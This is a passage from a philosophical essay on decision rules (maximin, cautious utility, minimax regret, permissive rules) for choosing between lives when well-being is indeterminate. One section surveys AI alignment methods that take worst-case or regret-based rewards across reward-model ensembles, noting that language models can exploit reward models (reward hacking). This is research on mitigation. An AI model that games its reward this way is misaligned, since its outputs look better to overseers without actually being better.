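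The translation is not entirely faithful to the model of Gilboa and colleagues, which uses many probability distributions but only one utility function. They explicitly assume that the decision-maker can rank all constant options, so her indecision never comes from difficulty in deciding what she wants. Precisifications of well-being create that difficulty. Because the model assumes a common scale from the start, the theorem does not help determine whether a score of 50 under hedonism represents the same level of well-being as a score of 50 under another view.

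*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) comes closer to the welfare case, because its decision-maker has several utility functions. In the paper's example, she faces a lottery with equal chances of paying nothing or $10,000. She cannot say what sure amount it is worth to her, but thinks anything from $3,500 to $4,500 is plausible. A cautious person would pay at most $3,500. The paper proves that if she starts with a suitable ranking by unanimity among her utility functions, and prefers the sure amount whenever she cannot otherwise compare it with a lottery, there is exactly one way to complete her ranking. She must value each lottery at the lowest sure amount that is equivalent to it under any of her utility functions.

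Using sure amounts of money solves the problem of levels here. Her utility functions may have quite different scales, but each values a certain $3,000 at $3,000. By contrast, the economist Fabio Maccheroni proposed a rule in 2002 that takes the lowest expected *utility* over a set of utility functions, which is much closer to maximin over precisifications. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that on Maccheroni's rule even a sure amount of money has several evaluations.

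### Cautious Utility and the endowment effect

In *Caution and Reference Effects*, the same economists (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) later extended the idea from money to bundles of different goods. They use their new model, *Cautious Utility*, to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more money for something they own than they would pay to get it. On their account, people may do this because they are unsure how much of one good is worth how much of another, whereas the usual explanation is that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

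The model describes each option as a change from a reference point, such as what a person owns now. She has a set $W$ of utility functions over such changes. For a lottery $p$, let $c(p, v)$ be the sum of money that is exactly as good as $p$ according to utility function $v$. The value of $p$ is then

$$V(p) = \inf_{v \in W} c(p, v),$$

where "inf" is the minimum, or the limit that the values approach if there is no minimum.

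The main example has two utility functions. A mug is worth $1 on one and $2 on the other. If a person buys a mug for $z$ dollars, the change is worth $1 - z$ on the first function and $2 - z$ on the second. The lower figure is $1 - z$, so she will pay at most $1. If she owns a mug and sells it for $r$ dollars, the change is worth $r - 1$ or $r - 2$. The lower figure is $r - 2$, so she will accept no less than $2. At a price of $1.50 she neither buys nor sells.

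The gap between her buying and selling prices arises because she judges each trade by its lowest assessment, which uses the mug's lower value when she buys it and its higher value when she sells it. If she used the *highest* assessment each time, she would pay up to $2 for a mug and sell it for as little as $1. Loss aversion does not explain the gap, because neither function weighs losses more than gains. She would be indifferent to a coin toss to win or lose a dollar, since it is worth zero on both functions.

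For riskless changes with linear utilities like these, the formula is the smallest-gain rule with gains measured in dollars. The status quo's advantage comes partly from this caution and partly from the set-up. The model has no separate rule favoring the status quo, but it measures everything from a reference point, so doing nothing is worth exactly zero on every utility function, while the value of any trade between mugs and money depends on which function is used. Anyone who measured from a different point would be cautious about different trades.

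Some evidence supports the model as a description of behaviour. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite work by Jonathan Chapman and others, who found no correlation between the endowment effect and people's aversion to losing bets. A sizable share of participants showed the endowment effect without the aversion, which is hard to explain if both come from an exaggerated dislike of losses. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also cite literature reviews in which the endowment effect is weaker for familiar goods, as we would expect if it comes from doubt about trade-offs. But there are other explanations. Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick proposed that people know what a mug is worth to them, but refuse to pay more than its usual price or accept less because that would be a bad deal. This also produces a gap between buying and selling prices, even when people have no doubt about value.

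None of this evidence shows that the caution is wise. And some of the behaviour the model explains looks like a response to ignorance rather than indeterminacy, since information about an object's value can shrink or even remove the endowment effect.

Using money as the measure has a further drawback, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say in a footnote that the choice is "not entirely without loss". Suppose the person in the example can have either a free mug or $1.50. In dollars, the mug's lowest value is $1, so she takes the money. Measured in mugs, the mug is worth 1 on both functions, but $1.50 is worth 1.5 on one and only 0.75 on the other, so she takes the mug. Her choice depends on the unit of measurement, even though her caution and her utility functions stay the same.

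Someone applying the model to lives would also have to choose a yardstick, such as extra years of healthy life. On each precisification, some number of extra years would be as good as the change from S to M, and some number would be as good as the change from S to N. The rule could then compare the lowest number for M with the lowest for N. This would work formally if more healthy years were better on every admissible precisification. But the concept of well-being doesn't establish that years are the right measure, and a different measure could reverse the choice between M and N.

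### Twofold preferences

Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study a rule that is stricter than unanimity. It requires the new option at its worst to beat the status quo at its best. They state it for gambles. If $E_\pi[x]$ is the expected utility of gamble $x$ under the probability distribution $\pi$, a person gives up the status quo $s$ for a new option $a$ only if

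$$\min_{\pi \in C} E_\pi[a] > \max_{\pi \in D} E_\pi[s],$$

where $C$ is the set of distributions she applies to the new option and $D$ is the set she applies to the status quo. The two sets must overlap but need not be the same. A doctor might use a larger set for a new treatment than for the standard one, for example, to hold the new treatment to a more demanding standard. If the sets are equal, the welfare version is that a person may leave S for A only if $\min_i u_i(A) > \max_i u_i(S)$.

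M passes this test in the original table, because its lowest value is 52 and S is worth 50 in every column. But suppose M, worth (55, 54, 52), is the status quo, and the alternative is an improved version worth three more points in every column, or (58, 57, 55). The improved version is better on every precisification, but the rule rejects it because its lowest value only equals M's highest. Changing the scales can make the rule reject even M. If we add 20 to the objective-goods column, S's highest value is 70 and M's lowest is 54, so the rule requires the person to stay in chronic pain.

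Echenique and colleagues present this as deliberate. They have in mind people who know the range of results an option could have but cannot work out how those results depend on the facts. One of their examples is the ancient Romans, who added wine to water for sanitary reasons without knowing about microorganisms. Another is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do, but people often bid differently. A bidder who sees only the range of possible results for each bid may not notice that bidding her own value is never worse. If she also considers every belief about the other bids possible, the twofold rule does not exclude any bid.

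A similar excuse is hard to find in the case of welfare, because anyone who has the table can compare M with its improved version one column at a time. The twofold rule instead compares the new life on one precisification with the old life on another. This is a little like refusing to say that a man is taller than his brother because he might fail a strict standard of tallness while his brother passes a lax one. The rule makes more sense for someone who knows only that a life could reasonably count as anything from 40 to 62, but even she needs the common scale for those numbers to mean anything.

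Echenique and colleagues note that when both rules use the same set of distributions, the difference between them disappears if the status quo is constant. Measuring gains from S makes the status quo constant, so an option passes the twofold test exactly when its smallest gain is above zero, which is also the condition for passing the unanimity rule.

A milder variant in the same paper judges both options by their worst cases, but uses fewer distributions for the status quo. It addresses a natural doubt about why anyone should be pessimistic about a new life and optimistic about the present one, as the main rule requires. If both options use the same set of distributions, the variant becomes ordinary maximin.

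The paper also shows how much depends on the caution axiom. Echenique and colleagues ask how a person who starts with twofold preferences might extend them to a complete ranking. Under weak conditions, she can give each option any value between its worst and best assessments, and the position within that range may differ between options. On our table, she could value P anywhere from 40 to 62 and E anywhere from 10 to 100. The caution axiom requires her to use the bottom of each range. The opposite axiom, which favours the uncertain option in every unclear comparison with a constant one, requires her to use the top, and E wins. So someone can be extremely strict about what she counts as clearly better and still choose permanent bliss when she has to rank everything.

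### Planning for the worst of several reward functions

Artificial intelligence researchers use worst-case rules when they are unsure what a system should aim for. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which a system treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they want. The system can then plan for the worst case across several reward functions that fit this evidence.

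More recent work applies similar ideas to language models. Developers commonly train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. But the language model may find answers that score highly without being better. One response is to train several reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three existing ways to combine their scores: take the average, take the minimum, or subtract from the average a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) discusses such ensembles alongside related methods that train on a cautious lower estimate of the reward.

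Taking the minimum is maximin over reward models, so it has the same problem of levels. The usual kind of reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer using only the difference between their scores. Suppose one model gives answers A and B scores of 3 and 2, and another gives them 1 and 4. The minimum is 1 for A and 2 for B, so B wins. If we add 5 to both of the second model's scores, it makes the same predictions as before, but the minima are now 3 and 2, so A wins. We could never learn from people's comparisons of A and B which version is right. Subtracting each model's score for some reference answer would fix this, as subtracting S did for lives, but someone would have to choose the reference answer.

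The set of candidate reward functions can also be too large for the worst case to be informative. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against worst-case rewards and tests them in settings that include traffic, glucose and pandemic environments and language-model training. If the reward function could take any form, it might assign a terrible reward to any action in a situation that the available data do not cover. Every policy that reached such a situation would then look equally bad. The paper's default measure therefore excludes those situations and takes the worst-case reward over the rest. Policies can then be compared, but a good worst-case score guarantees nothing about the unfamiliar situations, which are presumably where caution matters most.

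*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that worst-case value "is not always the right benchmark" and develops an alternative based on regret. A policy's low score under one reward model may only mean that this model gives every available policy a low score. Regret instead measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available under the same model.

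## Limiting the greatest regret

Applied to lives, regret is the amount by which a life falls short of the best one available, according to a given precisification. On precisification $i$, the regret of life A is

$$r_i(A) = \max_B u_i(B) - u_i(A),$$

where B ranges over all the available lives, including A itself. *Minimax regret* scores each life by its largest regret on any admissible precisification, and selects the life with the lowest score. The word has nothing to do with feelings here. A person in permanent bliss (E) would presumably never regret anything, but on the objective-goods precisification her life falls far short of what she could have had.

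The economist Charles Manski credits the rule to Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951 for decisions under uncertainty (*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, 2009). The table gives the regrets of the four lives when E scores 100 for pleasure. The best available scores are then 100 for pleasure (from E), 56 for desire (from P) and 52 for objective goods (from M).

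| Option | Pleasure | Desire | Objective goods | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, the status quo | 50 | 6 | 2 | 50 |
| M, a cure for chronic pain | 45 | 2 | 0 | 45 |
| P, engineered mood with some lost capacities | 38 | 0 | 12 | 38 |
| E, permanent engineered bliss | 0 | 16 | 42 | 42 |

Minimax regret chooses P, although P is ten points worse than S on objective goods and so is not a determinate improvement. On the same numbers, the unanimity rule and maximin both choose M. Minimax regret differs because it counts a missed gain as a loss. On the pleasure precisification, someone who stays at S misses out on 50 points, and even the cure leaves her 45 points short.

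The rule also gives S no special role. S is not the best life in any column, so deleting it from the table would not change the regret of any other life.

### Options that nobody chooses

Suppose E is no longer available, perhaps because the procedure is illegal. The best pleasure score falls to 62, and the greatest regrets are now 12 for S, 7 for M and 12 for P. M now has the lowest, so the person gets P if E is available and M if it isn't, although she doesn't get E in either case.

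Adding E raises the pleasure regrets of M and P by 38 points each. M's greatest regret was already for pleasure, so it rises from 7 to 45. P's greatest regret was 12, for objective goods, but its pleasure regret rises from 0 to 38, so its greatest regret is now 38, which is lower than M's.

Comparing the lives two at a time gives an even stranger result. With x at 100, E beats each of the others. Against P, for instance, E's greatest regret is 30 and P's is 38. M also beats P, with a greatest regret of 7 against P's 12. So P, which wins when all four lives are available, would lose to M alone and to E alone.

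*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who minimizes regret and finds three of her four actions equally good. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she no longer finds the other two equally good and will take only one of them. This cannot happen under maximin, because a life's lowest value stays the same whatever else is available.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection to minimax regret in 1954. He thought that removing an undesirable option should not change the choice among the rest, a principle now known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, replies that breaking the principle matters only if it makes the outcome worse, and that minimax regret does not lead people to choose dominated options. It does rule out dominated options among the four lives, because a life that is better than another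 in every column also has less regret in every column. But M, P and E are all undominated, so Manski's reply would justify choosing any of them, and it doesn't explain why the availability of E should decide between M and P.

A better answer is that not every unchosen option can make a difference. The economist Jörg Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, replaces Chernoff's principle with a weaker one, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts unchanged. Applied to lives, the weaker principle allows new options to alter the choice among the old ones only if, on some precisification, a new option is better than all the old ones. An option like S, which is worse than M in every column, therefore has no influence. As *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out, the weaker principle also rules out the decoy effect, in which people become keener on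 an option when someone adds an inferior version of it. Chernoff's word "undesirable" doesn't really fit E, which is the best life available on one admissible precisification.

Stoye also treats violations of Chernoff's principle as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity. Similarly, minimizing regret with only one admissible precisification just means choosing the best life, so unchosen options matter only when precisifications disagree. This explains the behaviour but doesn't justify it, since a supporter of maximin accepts the same disagreement and has no such problem. To justify it, one would have to say that a missed opportunity is a real loss to a person, which is plausible if she could complain that someone denied her E, but less plausible if she is choosing for herself and doesn't want E anyway.

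In practice, whoever draws up the list of options could also influence the choice. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is best in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable new option. This is easy to do with the four lives.

| Added option (pleasure, desire, objective goods) | Greatest regret of M, P and E | Choice |
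|---|---|---|
| None | 45, 38, 42 | P |
| An ascetic life of great achievement (0, 0, 90) | 45, 50, 80 | M |
| A more intense bliss with nothing else (120, 0, 0) | 65, 58, 42 | E |

The added life is not chosen in either case. A clinic that wanted to sell E would only have to offer a more extreme option beside it. The same paper proves that any rule based on regrets, however it combines them, violates Chernoff's principle unless it reduces to minimizing expected loss under some fixed probabilities. For lives, that would mean averaging across precisifications.

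### Following the highest stakes

The unanimity rule and maximin gave the same answer however blissful E was. But if all four lives remain available, the choice under minimax regret changes twice as E's pleasure score x varies.

| Pleasure score of E | Choice | Greatest regret of the chosen life |
|---|---|---|
| Below 67 | M | 7 to 12 |
| 67 to 104 | P | 12 to 42 |
| Above 104 | E | 42 |

M and P tie when x is 67, and P and E tie when x is 104. Once x passes 62, each further point adds one point to both M's and P's regret for pleasure, while E's greatest regret stays at 42, its shortfall in objective goods. E must therefore win if x is large enough. Making E worse in other ways only raises the value of x at which it wins. Even if E left a person with no objective goods, it would win once x passed 114.

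So the choice depends most on whichever precisification has the most at stake, even if it is no more plausible than the others. Ordinary medicine rarely produces enormous gains in one good at the expense of the rest, but a technology that optimizes for pleasure alone could. The rule would then stop protecting people in the cases that made them want protection. The same would happen with a miserable life of extraordinary achievement.

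A similar pattern appears in work on climate policy. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, apply minimax regret to a disagreement that is partly about values. Economists reduce future costs by a *discount rate* to compare them with present ones, and on a standard formula the rate is

$$\delta = \rho + \eta g.$$

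Here $g$ is the future growth of consumption, an empirical matter. But $\rho$ expresses how much less the welfare of later generations counts, and $\eta$ expresses how much equality of consumption matters. Nicholas Stern used a $\rho$ of 0.001 and favoured rapid cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus used 0.03 and favoured slower ones. Economic data would not settle which of them was right about $\rho$.

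DeCanio and colleagues combined seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 per cent, with six climate models. They worked out the best policy for each of the 42 combinations, then compared the greatest regret of each of these policies and of doing nothing. They repeated this under nine assumptions about the costs of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. The policy whose greatest regret was smallest was always one designed for a discount rate of 2 per cent.

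The result is near the low end of the range, and one illustration suggests why. At a 5 per cent rate, doing nothing costs 0.79 per cent of the present value of future world output, against 0.51 per cent under the best policy. At a 1 per cent rate, the figures are about 42 per cent and 3.5 per cent. Far more is at stake at low rates, so they influence the result most. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the model is simple.

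DeCanio and colleagues offer the result as a new reason for using a low rate. Someone who rejects low rates on ethical grounds may reply that it gives her no reason to think them correct, and that the result depends mostly on including them in the list. Their answer is that the rule could help build a consensus. If people disagree about the rate, minimizing the greatest regret limits how bad the policy can look to any of them. That seems a reasonable aim when the competing views belong to different people who all have to live with the policy. It has less force for a single person whose concept of well-being is vague, since her precisifications are not people who need to agree.

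### Comparing units across precisifications

Minimax regret avoids maximin's problem with levels, since a constant added to one column cancels out of every regret. But the rule has to compare the size of shortfalls in pleasure with the size of those in objective goods, so it needs a common unit.

Suppose x is 100 and we multiply every objective-goods value by four. This changes only the unit in that column. P's shortfall there grows from 12 to 48, which is now its greatest regret. M's greatest regret is still 45, from pleasure, so we now choose M instead of P.

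A much smaller change in the other direction makes the rule select permanent bliss. Reducing the objective-goods values by ten per cent lowers E's greatest regret from 42 to 37.8, just below P's, which stays at 38. Someone who applied the rule at x = 100 would therefore have to be confident about the exchange rate between these two units to within ten per cent. It is hard to see what could justify such confidence, since the problem arose because there was no exchange rate between pleasure and other goods.

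One remedy is to rescale each column so that the best available life scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The rule then no longer chooses E, which is the worst of the four for both desire and objective goods and so has a greatest regret of 1 however high x is. But it chooses P for every x above 50, and still switches to M if E is removed. Because the scale now depends on which lives are available, adding a terrible life could also change the unit used to measure the others.

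The climate example also involves a hidden choice of units. DeCanio and colleagues measure regret in present value, which is natural for people deciding now. If they used values a century from now instead, regrets under a 5 per cent discount rate would be multiplied by a factor about 55 times as large as those under a 1 per cent rate. The ranking of policies under each rate would stay the same, but the policy with the smallest greatest regret could change.

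### Dividing people between two lives

In the cases so far, everyone receives the same life. Manski considers a planner who can give different treatments to different people, and minimax regret then requires her to do so.

In Manski's model, a status quo treatment is worth a known amount $a$ per person. An innovation is worth somewhere between $L$ and $H$, with $L < a < H$, so the planner doesn't know which is better. Suppose she gives the innovation to a share $b$ of the population. If it turns out to be worth $H$, she should have given it to everyone. Each person who went without lost $H - a$, so her regret is $(1-b)(H-a)$. If it turns out to be worth $L$, she should have given it to nobody, and her regret is $b(a-L)$.

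The first quantity falls as $b$ rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

$$(1-b)(H-a) = b(a-L), \quad\text{which gives}\quad b = \frac{H-a}{H-L}.$$

With $a = 50$, $L = 10$ and $H = 130$, the share is 80/120, or two-thirds. The greatest regret is then about 26.7 per person, compared with 40 if everyone received the innovation and 80 if nobody did. Maximin assigns the innovation to nobody because the lowest possible average, $50 - 40b$, is highest when $b$ is zero.

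Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a more general formula that also allows for uncertainty about the status quo. He argues for dividing people between the treatments because this balances the error of giving someone the innovation when the old treatment is better against the error of giving someone the old treatment when the innovation is better. A conventional policy of keeping the old treatment until there is strong evidence against it treats the first error as worse, and he sees no general reason for a planner to do so.

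These numbers also apply to a choice between S and E when E's pleasure score is 130. S is worth 50 on every precisification, and E is worth between 10 and 130. If the formula applies here too, the planner should put two-thirds of the population into permanent bliss and leave the rest as they are.

### What a trial could teach

Much of the appeal of dividing people between policies is that the planner learns from the results. In one of Manski's examples, a school district could add a summer programme before high school. Under the existing curriculum, students complete 2.7 years of high school on average. The district at first knows only that the average with the new programme must lie between 0 and 4, so under minimax regret it enrols 32.5 per cent of students. As the first students move through high school, the possible range shrinks, and the share enrolled from each new year group rises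 to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 per cent, once the district learns that the programme raises the average to 3.1. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski counts the loss of this kind of learning as a drawback of always favouring existing policies.

The planner could also learn from a trial of E. Suppose she doesn't yet know how many of a person's capacities the procedure destroys, and its objective-goods score could be anything from 10 to 30. If a trial shows that the score is 30, the range becomes 30 to 130 and the recommended share rises to 80 per cent. Further trials won't narrow the range, because the rest of it comes from differences between precisifications. Asking the people in permanent bliss wouldn't help, since they would presumably say that they were very happy, which the pleasure score already reflects. Every new group would therefore face a lottery with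 the same odds.

This makes it harder to answer the objection that dividing people treats similar people differently. Manski discusses this objection and replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment, and that societies already accept some unequal results of this kind, as in random tax audits and military draft lotteries. He also points to randomized medical trials, which doctors consider ethical only while nobody can tell which treatment is better. In medicine that condition is usually temporary, and the trial may end it. For S and E it would be permanent, so the planner could not tell either group that their unequal treatment would help her treat later groups better.

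Indeterminacy also changes the remaining consideration, the balancing of errors. If everyone stays at S, it is indeterminate whether anyone has the worse of the two lives, and the same is true if everyone moves to E. If the planner divides them, the people at S have the worse life on the pleasure precisification, and the people at E have it on the other two. So she has determinately given some people the worse life and others the better one, although there is no fact about which people are which. A planner who cares about the average may accept this. But someone who adopted a cautious rule to avoid making any particular person worse off has little reason to accept it, since two-thirds of the population would have a life that the unanimity rule would have kept them out of.

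## Whether indeterminacy is a reason for caution

A planner who moves two-thirds of a population into permanent bliss is doing what supporters of cautious rules hoped to prevent, but they still need to show that indeterminacy is a reason for caution. If a life's value differs across admissible precisifications, that might be a reason to keep people out of that life, or it might mean that choosing it is permissible.

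### The argument for protection

The case for caution has four premises.

1. Technology that strongly optimizes one measure of welfare will tend to find lives on which admissible precisifications disagree sharply.
2. Anyone who imposes such a life on another person relies on one disputed standard of welfare.
3. Some of these changes are irreversible.
4. Nobody should impose an irreversible change on another person unless every admissible standard counts it as an improvement.

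If these premises are all true, the unanimity rule is right about irreversible changes that one person makes to another's life. The argument doesn't support using the rule for reversible changes, or for people's choices about their own lives.

The claim about technology is a prediction, and it depends on what the technology is for. Of the four lives, E (engineered bliss) has the most pleasure and the least of everything else, so engineers who maximized pleasure would choose E. If they instead maximized the smallest gain within a life, they would reject E and P (engineered mood with some lost capacities) and choose M (the cure for chronic pain). Strong optimization therefore produces contested lives mainly when its target leaves out some of the disputed goods.

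The claim about relying on one standard applies to E but not to P, which is better than the status quo, S, on both pleasure and desire. A doctor who withholds P because of the lost capacities is herself relying on a single standard. If she says she is withholding it only because the standards disagree, she needs the last premise to explain why disagreement should favour S, since the standards disagree just as much about whether S is better than P.

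Williams mentions a principle that might support that premise, though he doesn't examine it in detail. Some philosophers believe in *moral safety*, the idea that if it is wrong to bring about an outcome, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about. One could extend this from risk to indeterminacy, so that if it is wrong to bring about an outcome, it is also wrong to do anything that does not determinately avoid it. If it is wrong to make someone worse off, it would then also be wrong to move her from S to P, because that does not determinately avoid making her worse off.

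But the same reasoning can also forbid leaving her at S. Suppose it is also wrong to deny someone a better life that she could easily have had. Withholding P does not determinately avoid that either, so the doctor acts wrongly either way. To avoid this result, a defender of caution has to say that making people worse off is wrong in a way that failing to make them better off is not. Many people believe this, but usually for reasons unrelated to vagueness. The argument for caution would then rest mostly on the difference between harming and failing to benefit.

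### No hidden fact

The main objection to caution is that when there is no fact about which option is better, there is no mistake to guard against. A doctor who doesn't know whether a drug destroys memory has a reason to hold back, because she may discover too late that it does. She has no such reason if she knows all the facts about S and P and there is no fact about which is better. As Williams points out, gathering evidence, hoping and fearing all seem out of place once someone knows that there is no fact to find.

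This objection needs a small qualification, because whether it succeeds depends on what indeterminacy is. If P and S are on a par, it succeeds. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, the doctor should have no confidence that P makes the patient worse off and no confidence that it doesn't. On the degree theory, with the three columns counting equally, she should be one-third confident that P makes the patient worse off. On Williams's classical supervaluationism, it is indeterminate whether she has made a mistake, so anyone who insists that she hasn't is treating an indeterminate question as settled.

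But it is also indeterminate whether withholding P would be a mistake, so this correction weakens the objection without giving a reason to prefer S.

If epistemicists are right, there is a true exchange rate between pleasure and other goods, and the doctor just doesn't know it. Williams doubts that their theory fits moral words. According to Williamson, we don't know the boundary of "blue" partly because small changes in how people use the word would have moved it. But if two communities applied "permissible" by quite different standards, we would naturally think that they disagreed about what is permissible, rather than that they were talking about different things. The word's reference seems too stable for Williamson's explanation to work for it.

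Even if there is a hidden fact about the exchange rate, ignorance of it might not justify caution. Williams imagines someone who could enter a virtual-reality simulation of her perfect life. She knows what it would be like, but not how much it matters that her friends there would be simulated. He thinks that uncertainty about values, unlike uncertainty about consequences, makes no difference to what a person ought to do. He is inclined to think that the ignorance epistemicists describe is factual, and so would matter, but he knows of no compelling argument either way. If it is factual, the usual response would be to weight the possible exchange rates by their probability. That would make the doctor more careful about P, but it wouldn't rule P out merely because P did worse on one possible exchange rate.

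### The Cabinet

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, studies a choice in which caution looks much less attractive. It uses the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's Cabinet, a machine that Alpha enters and Omega leaves. It is indeterminate whether Alpha and Omega are the same person. Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers her the chance to invest about $100 now so that Omega will receive thousands. Otherwise she can spend the money on a last party. Alpha is entirely selfish, but she cares about her own future as well as her present.

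Williams assigns a value of −100 to her life up to the Cabinet. Surviving adds 100, being rich afterwards adds another 100, and the party adds 10.

| Choice | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha an even chance of survival, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so she should invest. But in the Cabinet there is no probability of survival to use in this calculation. Alpha may know exactly what will happen to every particle in her body.

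One policy is to refuse every such offer, however much Omega would receive. Williams argues that this cannot be right if personal identity is what matters in survival. On that assumption, Alpha's selfish choices should take account of a later person's welfare if and only if that person is Alpha. Someone who always refuses gives Omega's welfare no weight, as if Omega were a stranger. If her policy were correct, it would follow that Omega is not Alpha, but we have stipulated that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Always investing also fails, because it treats indeterminate survival as survival.

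Under the unanimity rule, Alpha should refuse to invest if keeping the money is the status quo, because investing is worse for her if she is not Omega. This holds however large the payment to Omega is, just as E is never acceptable under the rule however high its pleasure score x is. If a change should count in a person's favour exactly when it benefits her, the rule seems to treat an indeterminate benefit as no benefit.

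A defender can reply that her rule is about what we may do to people, not what benefits them. A surgeon who refuses to operate without consent doesn't imply that the operation would do no good. This reply is fair for a doctor deciding about someone else, but less convincing for Alpha, who is deciding only for herself and wants only what is good for her.

A better reply is that following the unanimity rule differs from always refusing. Suppose someone has already invested Alpha's money and all she can do is cancel the deal and have her party. Cancelling is better only if Alpha is not Omega, so under the rule she should leave the money invested. If Omega were definitely someone else, she should cancel. The rule therefore distinguishes indeterminate survival from non-survival. Similarly, under the rule a person who is already at P should stay there, although she should move to S if P were determinately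 worse. This defence does not work for maximin, which ranks the party higher whoever holds the money, because −90 is higher than −100.

So the unanimity rule avoids the charge, but awkwardly. The weight it gives Omega's welfare depends on whether the money is with Alpha or in the investment, which has nothing to do with whether Omega is Alpha.

### Making up one's mind

Alpha could instead invest only when the payment is large enough. Williams thinks this policy fits best with theories on which truth comes in degrees, but he doesn't adopt those theories here. On the view he develops, Alpha might invest or refuse, even for the same payment. She may do whatever is best on at least one precisification, and she must decide arbitrarily which one to act on. If investing is best on a third of the precisifications, there should be a one-third chance that she invests.

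Williams argues that anyone who calls Alpha irrational for investing must think that she is not Omega, but it is indeterminate whether she is. The critic has therefore made the same kind of groundless judgment as Alpha, in the opposite direction, and anyone who stays neutral on the question has no basis for criticizing her. Because it is indeterminate whether her choice is rational, Williams compares it to a decriminalized act, which may go unpunished even if it is still illegal.

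Williams later applies the same idea to morality, arguing that a person may do anything that is not determinately wrong, because nobody could sanction her for it and remain neutral. He has also argued elsewhere that choices between competing values are choices under indeterminacy. If he is right, the account covers the four lives as well as the Cabinet.

On the more ambitious interpretation, choosing also changes what Alpha believes. By investing, she makes up her mind that she is Omega, and this commits her in later choices. She knows she has no grounds for this belief, but she forms it because she has to act and none of her options is neutral.

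Williams's account rules out compromise. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive or dead. An expensive treatment is best if he is alive, and no treatment is best if he is dead. A cheap, mediocre treatment might be a sensible hedge if the doctors were merely uncertain, but here it is best on neither precisification, so the account forbids it. The account also forbids Alpha to toss a coin to decide whether to invest, even if someone pays her a little to do so. Tossing the coin is worth 56 if she is Omega and −94 if she is not, so it is worse than investing in the first case and worse than refusing in the second. Alpha may therefore choose at random but may not choose to use a randomizing device, although the chances are the same. Williams finds this puzzling but sees no argument that it is wrong.

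The ban on compromise also applies to Manski's planner, who divides a population between S and E. Moving everyone to E would be best on the pleasure precisification, and leaving everyone at S would be best on the other two, so dividing the population is not best on any of them. A planner who followed Williams would choose one life for the whole population, and she might choose bliss.

Williams leaves some room for caution. An arbitrary judgment could easily have gone the other way, so someone who makes one must admit that her way of deciding is unreliable, even if she now believes she did the right thing. He thinks this explains the anxiety that such choices cause, and that moral people avoid them where they can. Someone who has promised a blue object, and could bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork, should bring the spoon.

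S is not the blue spoon, though a defender of caution might think it is. If the only options are S and P, S is the better life only on objective goods, so staying at S is no more determinately right than leaving. If M is available too, staying at S is determinately wrong. M is safe compared with S, but choosing it still takes a side when P and E are available, since M is the best of the four only on objective goods.

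Caution could also be a virtue without being a requirement. In a note, Williams suggests that some permissible choices might still be reckless, and others overcautious. He mentions the philosopher Isaac Levi, who would first identify the options that are best on some admissible view and then choose the one with the best worst case. In the case of the four lives, this rule would select M from among M, P and E. But like maximin, it compares levels across precisifications. It also guards only against recklessness, and a person who is lonely and miserable at S might reasonably care more about avoiding overcaution.

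The more serious limit to Williams's argument is that it protects people only from neutral critics. When a doctor moves a patient from S to P, the patient may not be neutral, because she may have decided long ago that her capacities matter more to her than her mood. She will then judge that the doctor has harmed her, and the doctor can reply only with an equally groundless judgment. Bystanders can't settle the dispute without making such a judgment themselves. Protection from neutral critics may be enough to excuse a choice about one's own life, but it is a weak justification for permanently changing someone else's.

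### Permissive rules

Susanna Rinard goes further than Williams in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015). She considers people whose beliefs are best represented by a set of probability functions. An action is determinately permissible if it is permissible according to every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible according to none. If it is permissible according to some functions but not others, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible. She thinks other philosophers missed this answer because they assumed that a decision theory must classify every action as either permissible or impermissible.

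For the four lives, her view implies that staying at S is determinately impermissible, because M is better in every column. M, P and E are each the best life in one column, so for each of them it is indeterminate whether choosing it is permissible. This may be true, but it doesn't help a doctor choose among the three, and it supports neither caution nor permissiveness.

The philosopher Adam Bales calls Williams's position the *liberal* rule. If some options are determinately permissible, we may choose only from those. If none are, we may choose any option that is permissible on at least one precisification. When x is 100, this rule permits M, P and E. Ruling out one-sided views of welfare might not exclude E. If pleasure has half the weight and the other two goods have a quarter each, E scores 62.5, against 55 for P and 54 for M.

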